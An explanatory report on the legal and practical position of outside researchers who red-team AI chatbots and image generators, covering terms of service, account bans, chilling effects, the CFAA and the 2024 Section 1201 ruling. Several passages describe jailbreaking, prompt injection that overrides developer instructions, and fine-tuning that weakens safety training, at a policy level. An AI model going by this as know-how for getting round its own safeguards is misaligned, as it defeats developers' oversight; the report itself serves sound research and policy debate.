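# Legal safe harbors and data access for outside researchers testing AI systems

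## Who tests AI systems from outside, and on whose terms

In outside testing, people whom the developer did not hire or select examine released AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators. These testers include academics, journalists, artists, security specialists and curious customers. They look for flaws, which in this field means any behaviour of an AI system that causes or risks harm. Examples include a chatbot encouraging self-harm or leaking personal data, as well as conventional security holes.

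Much of this work is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker. AI researchers use the term more broadly. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) applied it to tests for a far wider range of flaws than security teams look for, by people who may or may not have the developer's consent. Most of the legal and practical difficulty of outside testing comes from the lack of that consent. Red teaming is only one part of evaluation. For example, a researcher who counts how often a chatbot gets an election date wrong is evaluating it without attacking it.

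### Four kinds of tester

Testers differ in who chose them and in how much of the system they can see.

A developer's own staff have the most access to its AI systems. They can test a model before release, examine its internal workings, turn off its safeguards and study records of how customers use it. Their employer also decides what they work on and what they may publish.

Invited testers are contractors, academics and assessment organisations picked by the developer. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes internal and external red teaming and consultation with outside experts. The invitation determines a tester's access, which may be a few weeks with an unreleased model or, for assessors embedded in a company, close to what an employee has. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were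 expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about how independent such evaluators are. Auditing has long raised the same worry, because a firm that chooses its own auditor can choose a friendly one.

Government testers work for public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers do not appoint them, but where no law compels access, the testers can examine unreleased models, or models without safeguards, only if the developer agrees.

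Outside researchers test AI systems on their own initiative, typically through an ordinary account that shows them only their own questions and the system's answers, as it would any customer. Their main value as witnesses is that nobody selected them, but this is also why nobody owes them anything. Longpre and colleagues credited them with finding, by early 2024, weaknesses in image generators and a wide range of ways to bypass the safeguards of released models. They also argued that a company's own safety team may be too small and too similar in background to represent users worldwide.

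People move between these groups. A university researcher may work for a developer by invitation one month and test its product uninvited the next. Some companies also run researcher access programmes, which give approved applicants free credits or deeper access to a model, effectively making them invited testers. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression in 2024 that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in, and that those without connections might never hear back. They based this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledged that the sample was skewed towards people who had gone ahead with such research.

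Outsiders can also test AI systems through two other channels that companies or organisers choose to open. Bug bounties are standing or time-limited offers to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's programme, for example, invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report security flaws. In public red-teaming events, a crowd tests chosen systems under an organiser's rules.

### Hosted and downloadable models

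How much an outsider relies on the developer depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model, like those behind the best-known chatbots, runs on computers that the developer controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

Hosting an AI system gives its developer considerable control over outside research. Anyone can query a search engine without signing in, but the leading AI services have generally required an account, which the company can refuse or close. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that researchers can read public posts on a social network, whereas only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Outside researchers can therefore show that a flaw exists by producing it, but they can't tell how many people have encountered it.

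The developer can also change the model or withdraw it. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI declines to promise its services "forever or in their current form". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify or discontinue its services "at any time without notice", though it commits to try to give reasonable warning before discontinuing one. A tester may therefore be unable to check a March result in June. The company may have fixed the flaw or replaced the model for unrelated reasons, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. Even a single refusal is hard to interpret, because the model may have refused, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the app may have cut off the answer.

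A downloadable model removes most of these obstacles. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Researchers don't need permission for each test and have no account to lose. The copy doesn't change after it is downloaded, so other people can repeat the experiment on the same model. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that outside research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, because researchers could run them locally, and OpenAI's models, because they were capable, popular and easy to reach by API.

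Researchers' freedom to test downloaded weights has limits. Weights usually come with a licence, and the one for Llama 2, a model from 2023, ended a user's rights if the user drew on its outputs in intellectual property litigation. A company that invokes such a clause can make further use unlawful, but it cannot delete copies that researchers have already downloaded. The larger limit is scientific, because testing the weights alone leaves out the filters, hidden instructions and interface that a company adds to its product, and researchers mostly want to test products that millions of people already use. Researchers who want to know how ChatGPT affects its users have to test ChatGPT itself, as customers of OpenAI.

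### What a researcher accepts on signing up

Customers must accept terms of service, the contract that governs use of the system. This contract includes a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and outputs. If a customer violates the policy, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have very similar terms on the points that matter to testers.

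All three restrict what a user may try to produce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a long list of prohibited content, including weapons designs, material promoting violent extremism, disinformation, encouragement of self-harm and sexually explicit content. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, but users may also no longer engage in "sustained and needless" cruelty to the company's models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, prohibit "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" and require users to follow a separate set of usage policies. Such rules are a problem for testers, who have to ask a chatbot for extremist propaganda to learn whether it will write it.

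Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar list but ends with an unusual provision that the company "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where benefits to the public substantially outweigh harms. Google also mentioned journalistic and academic uses in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. This wording is the most favorable of the three to researchers, but it protects them only weakly. The policy does not explain how to request an exception, and "may" leaves the decision to Google, which might not make it until after the test is over.

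The bans on evading safeguards affect red teaming most directly. OpenAI forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic forbids intentionally getting around its guardrails, including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use*, an independent archive's July 2026 record of Google's general Terms of Service, Google bans attempts to defeat a model's safeguards "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". Anthropic and Google can therefore permit red teaming, but they decide who gets permission, and a tester who has it is no longer quite an outsider.

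Some of the exceptions in these documents are easy to misread. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, but that clause covers using its model, Claude, to examine other software and does not permit attacks on Claude itself. Approved applicants to the company's verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences may get a version of Claude with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic also asks anyone who encounters a harmful or biased output to report it, which helps users who find flaws by accident more than those who search for them.

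Other clauses are meant to protect the companies' business but also restrict researchers. OpenAI bars the use of outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's usage policy is broader and requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. Google, in the clause that ConductAtlas recorded, bars the use of AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology". Safety researchers often do train models on other models' outputs, for instance to build a detector that recognises harmful answers. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow some of this work by letting API customers use outputs, within limits, to build models that mainly sort or classify data.

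Terms of service also restrict automation, which a serious evaluation may need in order to send thousands of prompts. OpenAI forbids users of its consumer service to extract output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic generally forbids bots and scripts unless the user connects through an API key. Researchers who want large samples therefore use the API, under a different contract, and what they test there may differ from the app the public uses.

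Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover publishing an accurate but embarrassing finding. Anthropic may never have meant it that way, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

The companies keep wide powers to close accounts. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access if it determines that a user broke the rules, or that the use "could cause risk or harm" to the company or anyone else. For European users, it must act "reasonably and objectively" and make reasonable efforts to give notice, with exceptions. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, and its consumer terms deny refunds to users who lose a subscription for breaking the rules. Opening a second account to get around a ban is also a violation.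 Google combines automated detection with human review. Its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people holds years of email and files. All three companies accept appeals, but each decides appeals against its own penalties.

Anthropic and OpenAI also use their terms to prepare for legal action against users. Users of Anthropic's consumer service agree that breaking its rules would cause the company "irreparable harm", and they give up the right to make Anthropic prove actual damage before a court orders them to stop. OpenAI sends most disputes with users outside Europe to private arbitration, but its terms still allow court orders against "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

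Not every test ends in a ban. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly, although several companies, including OpenAI, had suspended accounts over public-interest research. The contracts let a company ignore breaches for years and then act on one it dislikes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state that a delay in enforcing a term does not waive it.

### What outside researchers ask for

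Researchers have answered with requests of three kinds, which are easy to run together because campaigners often present them as one package.

A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action. Longpre and colleagues, whose paper set out the case for a 2024 campaign, wanted companies to make this promise to anyone doing good-faith research, meaning tests done to find or fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. In return, researchers would follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, its published rules for testing its systems and reporting findings.

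A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. To prevent this, it can offer a technical safe harbor, a commitment not to suspend or restrict accounts for research that meets stated conditions. For many academics, this matters more than protection from an unlikely lawsuit, because they use the same account for the rest of their work.

The remaining request is for data, or for deeper access than any account provides. Even a researcher whose account is safe sees only what a customer sees. Longpre and colleagues listed what fellow researchers often needed: the scores a model gives to each possible next word before it picks one, the version of the model from before its developer trained it to behave well, and a fixed copy that does not change during a study. They also complained that developers disclose little about how and where people use their systems. Without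 such records, outsiders cannot tell how common a harm is. Under a safe harbor, a company only has to refrain from acting against researchers, whereas providing data or deeper access costs money and raises questions about users' privacy and trade secrets that a promise not to sue does not.

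## How account bans and legal threats deter researchers

A company that reserves the right to ban or sue outside testers can reduce testing even if it never uses that right. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which researchers avoid, narrow or don't publish work because they fear the consequences. Campaigners for a safe harbor argued in 2024 that AI companies' terms of service were having this effect. The claim is hard to prove because the best evidence for it would be studies that were never done.

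To show that bans and legal threats deter researchers, someone has to identify work that a researcher dropped, cut down or kept private, and show that the reason was the threat of a ban or legal action rather than a shortage of money, data or interest. Evidence that companies ban researchers is not enough, because a ban may stop a study outright without frightening anybody, and some researchers carry on after one. Evidence that researchers are worried is not enough either, since worried people often go ahead. Both are still relevant, because a fear of suspension is more reasonable where suspensions happen. Most of the record consists of bans and fears, with only a few cases of research that demonstrably changed.

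### Bans and threats over AI testing

The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist. In December 2023 he posted images from Midjourney, a paid image generator, that appeared to copy other people's copyrighted work. After he spoke out about it, Midjourney banned him and wiped his account, according to DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023). Southen said he also lost his place in the company's Discord chat group, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money*. He told Xfire that others were posting similar images and that Midjourney singled him out for being critical (*Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*). Midjourney gave him no reason, so the motive is his inference.

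Southen said that Midjourney changed its terms within 48 hours of his report, but accounts differ on what it added. DailyAI described a new clause that forbade users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", under threat of legal action or a permanent ban. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), which supported a copyright exemption for AI research, instead cited a passage warning that if a user's knowing infringement cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Both clauses are ostensibly about infringers, but a tester could fall under either, because showing that a generator copies films requires making it produce the copies.

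This made the research more expensive but did not stop it. Longpre and colleagues noted that the cost of suspensions without refunds quickly reaches hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. Southen opened new accounts anyway, and Midjourney banned those too. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, published the findings in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. His case is good evidence that a company will punish an unwelcome tester, but not that punishment works, at least on someone as stubborn as Southen. Nobody knows how many other artists were deterred by what happened to him.

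Midjourney also banned Tim Boucher, an artist and author in Canada, after he revealed that it could generate nude images. Boucher told the Daily Dot that his account disappeared less than 24 hours after an article about his discovery appeared. He had found the flaw by accident while asking for pictures of a "dystopian resort". After the ban, he asked Midjourney for a refund, his earlier images and an explanation, but had received no reply when The Debrief published *Whistleblower who exposed Midjourney's nude image generation banned from platform*.

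A third Midjourney ban is harder to classify because it may have been ordinary moderation. The video editor Justin Brown generated realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives for a series about how AI would "revolutionize the blackmail industry", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating*. Brown said he meant them as a warning about misinformation. But a blackmailer's account would have looked much the same to a moderator, and fake pictures of real people can do damage whatever their maker intended.

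Longpre and colleagues also knew of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspending accounts during public-interest research, though they called Midjourney the most prolific. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what those researchers were doing or whether they abandoned the work.

After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought in early 2024 to have claims dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument in its own defence and was not suing the Times over its tests, but it had still told a court that prompting a chatbot to expose its flaws could be hacking. A large newspaper with lawyers on retainer can deal with such an allegation more easily than a graduate student can.

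### Work that researchers narrowed or held back

A few cases come closer to the standard. In *Masterkey*, a study of chatbot safeguards that appeared at a security conference in February 2024, Deng, Liu, Li and colleagues wrote that they had run only a "small experiment" for one part of their work because of rate limits and the risk of account suspension. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers submitted this sentence to the US Copyright Office. It is probably the most useful line in the AI record because the researchers themselves stated in the paper that they had done less and why. It is still a modest example, since they published the study, and rate limits cap how fast anyone can send requests, so they would have slowed the work even if the researchers had not feared suspension.

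Shayne Longpre, the lead author of the safe-harbor paper, gave another example at an April 2024 hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). Researchers in his laboratory at MIT were thinking about evaluating "open AI systems" (probably a mistranscription of "OpenAI systems"). They read the terms and emailed the company, which never replied, leaving them with "lingering concerns" about liability, including whether opening a new account after a suspension would make matters worse. An opponent of the exemption took this to mean that the laboratory had discontinued the project. Longpre had not said so, and his testimony is stronger evidence that the researchers hesitated than that they gave up.

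At the same hearing, a representative of HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, described a problem with reporting flaws. A customer may hire testers to examine a product built on another company's language model. Testers who find a flaw in the underlying model have the customer's permission to test the product but no promise from the model's developer. She said there had been some concern about whether to report such flaws. Legal uncertainty would do serious harm if it led testers to keep flaws to themselves, though she gave no count of such cases.

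The broadest account of these pressures is the set of six themes that Longpre and colleagues drew from their informal conversations with colleagues. Half of them describe chilling effects directly:

- Researchers delay or limit safety work because they need the same accounts for other projects, and many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first.
- They are unsure how much to publish, so some share findings only with close contacts, or late.
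- They choose safer subjects, for instance testing text when images would be more provocative, or mild attacks in place of dangerous ones.

The remaining themes are favouritism in access programmes, the absence of agreed norms for testing and disclosure, and the choice between open and closed models. Researchers can face all of these obstacles even if they don't fear retaliation.

The paper doesn't report how many people raised each theme. The sample's acknowledged skew towards people who went ahead with their research could make the problem look smaller than it is, because the sample left out anyone deterred altogether by uncertainty about liability. But the participants were also colleagues of people campaigning for a remedy, which could make the problem look larger. The discussions alone don't show which bias was stronger.

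An open letter supporting the proposal gathered more than 350 signatures. Campaigners cited it as proof of a broad chilling effect, but it shows only that the worry was common, not that any project was abandoned. The letter, the paper, Longpre's testimony and the submission to the Copyright Office also came from an overlapping group of people, and Southen is a co-author of the paper, so these sources are better treated as one body of evidence than as independent confirmations. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office accepted that something was restricting this research, but it attributed the restriction to terms of service and their enforcement, not to the copyright provision that campaigners wanted relaxed.

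### What happened to researchers who studied social media

The campaigners feared that AI companies would follow the example of social networks, which had a longer history of conflict with researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University team behind the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook objected to how the project collected data. The team also lost access to Facebook's data tools for researchers, which endangered their other work.

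In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking law, as Nayar wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports CCDH in the case. The contract claim concerned scraping, the automated collection of posts, which X's terms forbid. X also argued that the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising.

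In March 2024 Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed X's suit in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). He wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", a line quoted in Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X appealed. The appeal court heard argument on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case page from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that has filed briefs for CCDH. Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that the judges appeared sceptical of X's claims and that one doubted the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

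CCDH may well win, but it will still have spent more than three years defending itself over research that a judge thought the law did not allow X to punish. A researcher deciding whether to publish has to weigh the length of a case as well as its likely result. Companies can also sue over things other than breaches of their terms of service. X has been suing another watchdog, Media Matters, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. In December 2025 a US appeal court lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to request the order, as Varona (2025) reported in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*.

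The social media record also includes a count of abandoned projects, which the AI record lacks. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. Respondents reported 30 cancelled projects and 47 stalled ones, according to Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers*. CJR reported in *What happened to academic research on Twitter* that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, stalled or moved to other platforms. Another 47 projects continued, though Mezha.Media noted that some of these researchers had trouble collecting new data.

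Those figures mostly reflect restrictions on data access rather than legal threats, although X had sued CCDH two months earlier. X had ended free academic access to a tool that supplied data on about 10 million posts a month, and it now charged up to $42,000 a month for access. Dang, who reported the survey for Reuters, linked the cancellations to these restrictions. A majority of respondents feared that X would sue them, but that finding was separate and not linked to any cancelled projects. A researcher who can't afford the data has to stop whether or not a lawsuit is likely. The survey sampled only researchers affected by the new policies, so it is weak evidence of how common cancellation was in the field as a whole.

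An audit of TikTok shows the same difference between blocking research and deterring it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes a study that used automated accounts to examine how the platform recommends videos. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In some countries, including Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit. This is a direct and well-documented loss of research, but the bans blocked the team rather than deterring it, since it had tried to run the audit. The platform also had a legitimate reason to remove automated accounts, since propagandists use them too. A promise not to sue would not have helped the Italian part of the study, and lower prices would have helped most of the projects on X more than such a promise.

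### Research that went ahead anyway

Plenty of people have tested AI systems in breach of the rules and published the results under their own names, including many whose work Longpre and colleagues cited. One study in the U.S. Copyright Office record tested 13 "forbidden scenarios" from OpenAI's usage policy, such as fraud and hate speech, though OpenAI's lax enforcement probably made this easier.

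For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), researchers automatically collected answers from chatbots' public interfaces, although they acknowledged that terms of service may forbid this even for research. They sent at most 150 queries in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. They released their tool for others to use, but warned that other researchers might face legal or practical barriers in repeating the work. They found that API results are a poor guide to the product the public uses, so researchers need the automated testing that terms of service discourage.

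Some researchers aren't deterred because they have never thought about the legal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that many academics don't consider it or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. The paper recommends that they learn from journalists, who have long accepted that provocative work carries some risk and that lawyers try to manage that risk rather than eliminate it. It also observes that how much risk people can take depends on their identity and status. A tenured professor backed by a university's lawyers and a freelance artist paying for his own subscription may reasonably make different decisions about the same clause.

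This evidence shows that terms of service have not frozen outside research, but they may still have prevented a substantial amount of it. Counting published studies does not show how large the loss is, because a hundred published studies could exist alongside ten abandoned ones or two hundred.

### How to count research that never happened

Abandoned studies are hard to count because they leave no paper and often no proposal. A researcher who reads the terms of service and picks another topic may not remember the original idea a year later. Those who do remember have a reason to keep quiet, because explaining what they gave up means admitting that they planned to break a contract. The people deterred earliest, such as students who choose a different thesis, never join the networks from which campaigners recruit survey respondents.

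The debate lacks an estimate of the share of planned projects that researchers dropped, narrowed or withheld mainly because of the threat of suspension or a lawsuit. A better survey could provide one. It would sample at random from a list not compiled for the purpose, such as everyone who published on AI evaluation at the main conferences over several years, together with doctoral students in the same departments and technology journalists. It would follow up with people who did not reply. It would ask what researchers planned to test in particular projects, what changed, and when. It should list fear of suspension and fear of a lawsuit among ordinary reasons for dropping a study, such as cost, ethics review, missing data and loss of interest, to avoid steering respondents towards the answer the surveyors expect.

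Comparing companies could help test whether what researchers say about being deterred matches what they do. If one company promised not to punish good-faith testing and its rivals did not, researchers could count the studies of each company's products before and after the promise. They would also have to account for changes in price, popularity and access, which would be hard. X ended free data access and sued CCDH within months, so researchers could not attribute any later fall in research on the platform to either action alone.

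Comparing hosted models with downloadable ones doesn't show whether bans deter researchers. Early testing was concentrated on Meta's downloadable Llama models, perhaps because people wanted to avoid the risk of bans, but equally plausibly because they wanted deeper access and a stable copy.

An experiment would separate these causes more clearly. Its organisers could show researchers the same proposed study of the same chatbot, randomly vary only the terms of service, and ask whether they would go ahead. Researchers may not act as they say they would, but the experiment would isolate the effect of the terms. The organisers should report the answers separately for professors, students and researchers without an institution, because the average effect across all three groups could be close to zero even if the terms deterred everyone without an institution.

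## What anti-hacking and copyright law says about testing an AI model

A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms of service has broken a contract. The researcher may also have committed hacking, which is more serious because it can lead to prison. In the United States, two federal laws might apply. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) punishes people who access computers without permission. Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress added in 1998, forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress did not write either law with chatbots or the people who test them in mind, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from databases, passwords and DVDs.

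### What counts as unauthorized access

The CFAA's broadest offence is getting information from a computer by deliberately using it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has, which the act calls exceeding authorized access. Outsiders who have no right to use the computer act without authorization. People exceed authorized access if they may use the computer but take or change information in it that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

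In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) only if they obtain information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Looking at permitted information for a forbidden purpose doesn't count, though prosecutors and companies had argued for years that it did. On their reading, a breach of terms of service could be a federal crime. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that his job allowed him to search. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA. The majority called its test "gates-up-or-down" and warned that the government's reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals for breaking the rules on a work computer or a website.

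The ruling helps outside researchers a good deal, because usage policies are mostly rules about purpose and conduct. But the Court declined, in a footnote, to decide whether only a technical barrier can put part of a system off limits or whether a contract clause can too. A company could therefore still argue that its terms do so.

Researchers who return after a ban are in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself unauthorized access, but that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it continued after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and had tried to block it. A tester who opens a new account after a suspension resembles Power Ventures more than Van Buren. The tester could argue that an automated suspension notice may be less clear than a lawyer's letter, but few graduate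 students would want to risk a lawsuit on that argument.

The same CFAA provisions apply in criminal cases and private suits, but the risks differ. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. A first offence of obtaining information is normally a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, rising to five if the offender acted for financial gain, to further another crime, or to obtain information worth more than $5,000. A company that sues faces a lower standard of proof but must show a particular kind of harm, usually losses of at least $5,000 within a year. These can include the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion. In *Van Buren* the Court read the provisions on damage and loss as concerned with technological harms such as corrupted files, so a company would struggle to claim for bad publicity. A few hundred questions to a chatbot are unlikely to corrupt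 files, but a company could still meet the loss threshold by spending $5,000 on engineers' time to find out what a tester did.

### Whether a prompt can break into a computer

Testers of a hosted model usually have an account and type prompts into the company's interface. The dispute is over whether they gain unauthorized access by prompting the model to do something its developer tried to prevent. Albert, Penney and Kumar examined the question in 2024 for prompt injection, in which text fed to a model overrides its developer's instructions. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has argued that prompting a model past its restrictions can be unauthorized access.

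The argument for liability is that an open input box doesn't authorize everything a tester can do through it. Criminals have long broken into databases by typing commands into web forms that anyone could use, and nobody thinks the open form made that lawful. On this view, a safeguard marks some information as off limits, and a tester who knows that and gets the information anyway exceeds authorized access as *Van Buren* describes it. Having a login is no defense, because the offence applies to people who already have some right to use the system.

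The argument against liability is that most of what a safeguard blocks isn't stored anywhere. A model that writes a racist joke composes it with the same weights it uses to write a recipe, and the user was entitled to query those weights. The company is restricting how the system is used, and *Van Buren* held that restrictions on use do not create the offence. Safeguards are also inconsistent barriers. A model may refuse a request one day and grant it the next, and users sometimes get forbidden answers without trying. Such unpredictable barriers give people very little of the fair warning that a criminal statute should provide.

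The arguments against liability are stronger for most research on bias and harmful outputs, where the tester obtains only newly written text. Liability is easier to argue when a test extracts existing information that the company meant to keep private, such as another customer's conversation. A developer's hidden instructions to its model fall between these cases, since they are stored text but the model processes them every time it answers. Research on models that can act on other systems also carries more legal risk than research on what a chatbot writes. An assistant with access to a company's email can open real files, and a tester who manipulates it into doing so may have reached an area that is off limits in the ordinary sense.

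Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids nearly all of this. The researcher owns the machine, so nobody else's authorization is needed.

### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It also told them not to charge people with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking a contract or a website's rules, for example by embellishing a dating profile. A narrow exception covers agreements that bar someone from particular files, folders or accounts in all circumstances. The department would still treat people as unauthorized once they had received and understood an unambiguous written demand to stop.

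The part on security research fits AI testing badly because it defines the protected work as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that leaks customers' data has such a flaw. But if a chatbot rates identical job applications differently according to the applicant's name, nobody needs to exploit that flaw and no security patch would fix it, so a prosecutor could decide that studying it isn't security research. The part on terms of service still gives these researchers some protection, because it doesn't depend on what they are studying.

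The department has since also supported research into bias and other harmful outputs. In April 2024, during the copyright proceeding described below, its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) quotes the letter as saying that this research plays "a similar, critical, role" to security research. But that comparison still implies that the two are different, and the 2022 policy names only security research.

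The department's charging policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. Researchers who rely on it depend on prosecutors' discretion, because the policy doesn't narrow the law itself.

### The copyright law against picking digital locks

Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Congress wanted to stop people from breaking the encryption on films and music. But software is also copyrighted, so the section has caused trouble for people who repair tractors or look for security flaws in medical devices. A copyright owner can sue for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and wilful violations for profit are crimes.

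Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain otherwise lawful uses from copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must prove that the ban is harming such uses or probably will within the next three years. The first proceeding, completed in 2000, granted two exemptions. In the ninth, which ended in October 2024, the Register recommended more than two dozen.

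One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let people circumvent locks on generative AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), HackerOne and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported the petition but wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) said such work lacked legal protection "on par with security research".

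Trade groups for film, music, games, news publishing and apps opposed the proposed exemption, as did the bodies that license the digital locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, and the licensing bodies feared that an exemption for AI systems would let people break the locks on films. The opponents also argued that Congress should settle AI policy first. Their most effective point was that the supporters had not identified any digital lock that researchers needed to bypass. If companies were stopping research through their terms of service, an exemption from Section 1201 would not help, because the Copyright Office has no power to release anyone from a contract.

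### How the Copyright Office reached its refusal

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host and offer over the internet. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the supporters had offered no evidence about phones or televisions, and their material showed researchers testing downloadable models without difficulty. She also rejected a condition in their draft that could have applied to circumvention with the system operator's authorization, because researchers with that authorization would not need the exemption.

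She accepted much of the researchers' case and found their research "valuable and likely noninfringing". Some programs in a hosted AI system are probably copyrighted, but whether the model itself is remains unsettled, and users may never reach it directly. If the research infringed copyright at all, all four factors in the legal test for fair use would favour the researchers, because their purpose differs from the developer's, the software is more functional than creative, they copy little, and their papers don't compete with the product.

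But the researchers also had to show that Section 1201 itself hindered their work, and the Register examined the three barriers they had named.

The Register agreed that a password or an API key is a classic example of an access control. Someone who hacked the login system might well violate Section 1201, but nobody in the proceeding proposed to do that. The researchers described opening accounts in the ordinary way and then breaking the terms, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most of the federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission isn't circumvention, even if the user obtained them dishonestly. The Register added that she didn't approve of the conduct and was only finding that the statute didn't cover it.

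Rate limits fell outside Section 1201 for a different reason. The section protects measures that require a user to supply something, such as a key, to get in, whereas users comply with a rate limit by refraining from sending requests too quickly. One method the researchers had described as circumvention was to wait longer between requests after each error message. The Register thought this looked more like obeying the limit than evading it, and noted that OpenAI taught customers how to do it in its documentation.

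The Register divided guardrails into filters on a model's inputs and outputs, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and further training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text. None of them controls access to a work in the statutory sense, because users don't have to supply any information or go through any process to get past them. An almost infinite variety of prompts passes through them every day. The guardrails are also inconsistent. The Office cited Kang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when the testers did not try to evade them.

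Even if a guardrail counted as a lock, the Register doubted that prompts written to defeat it would circumvent it. The system processes them like any other prompt. They may defeat the developer's intention, but they don't disable or remove anything, and any penalty comes from how the company interprets its terms of service. She took a similar view of fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, but research in the record showed that this also happens by accident to people with harmless aims, which suggests that the safety training was not an effective lock.

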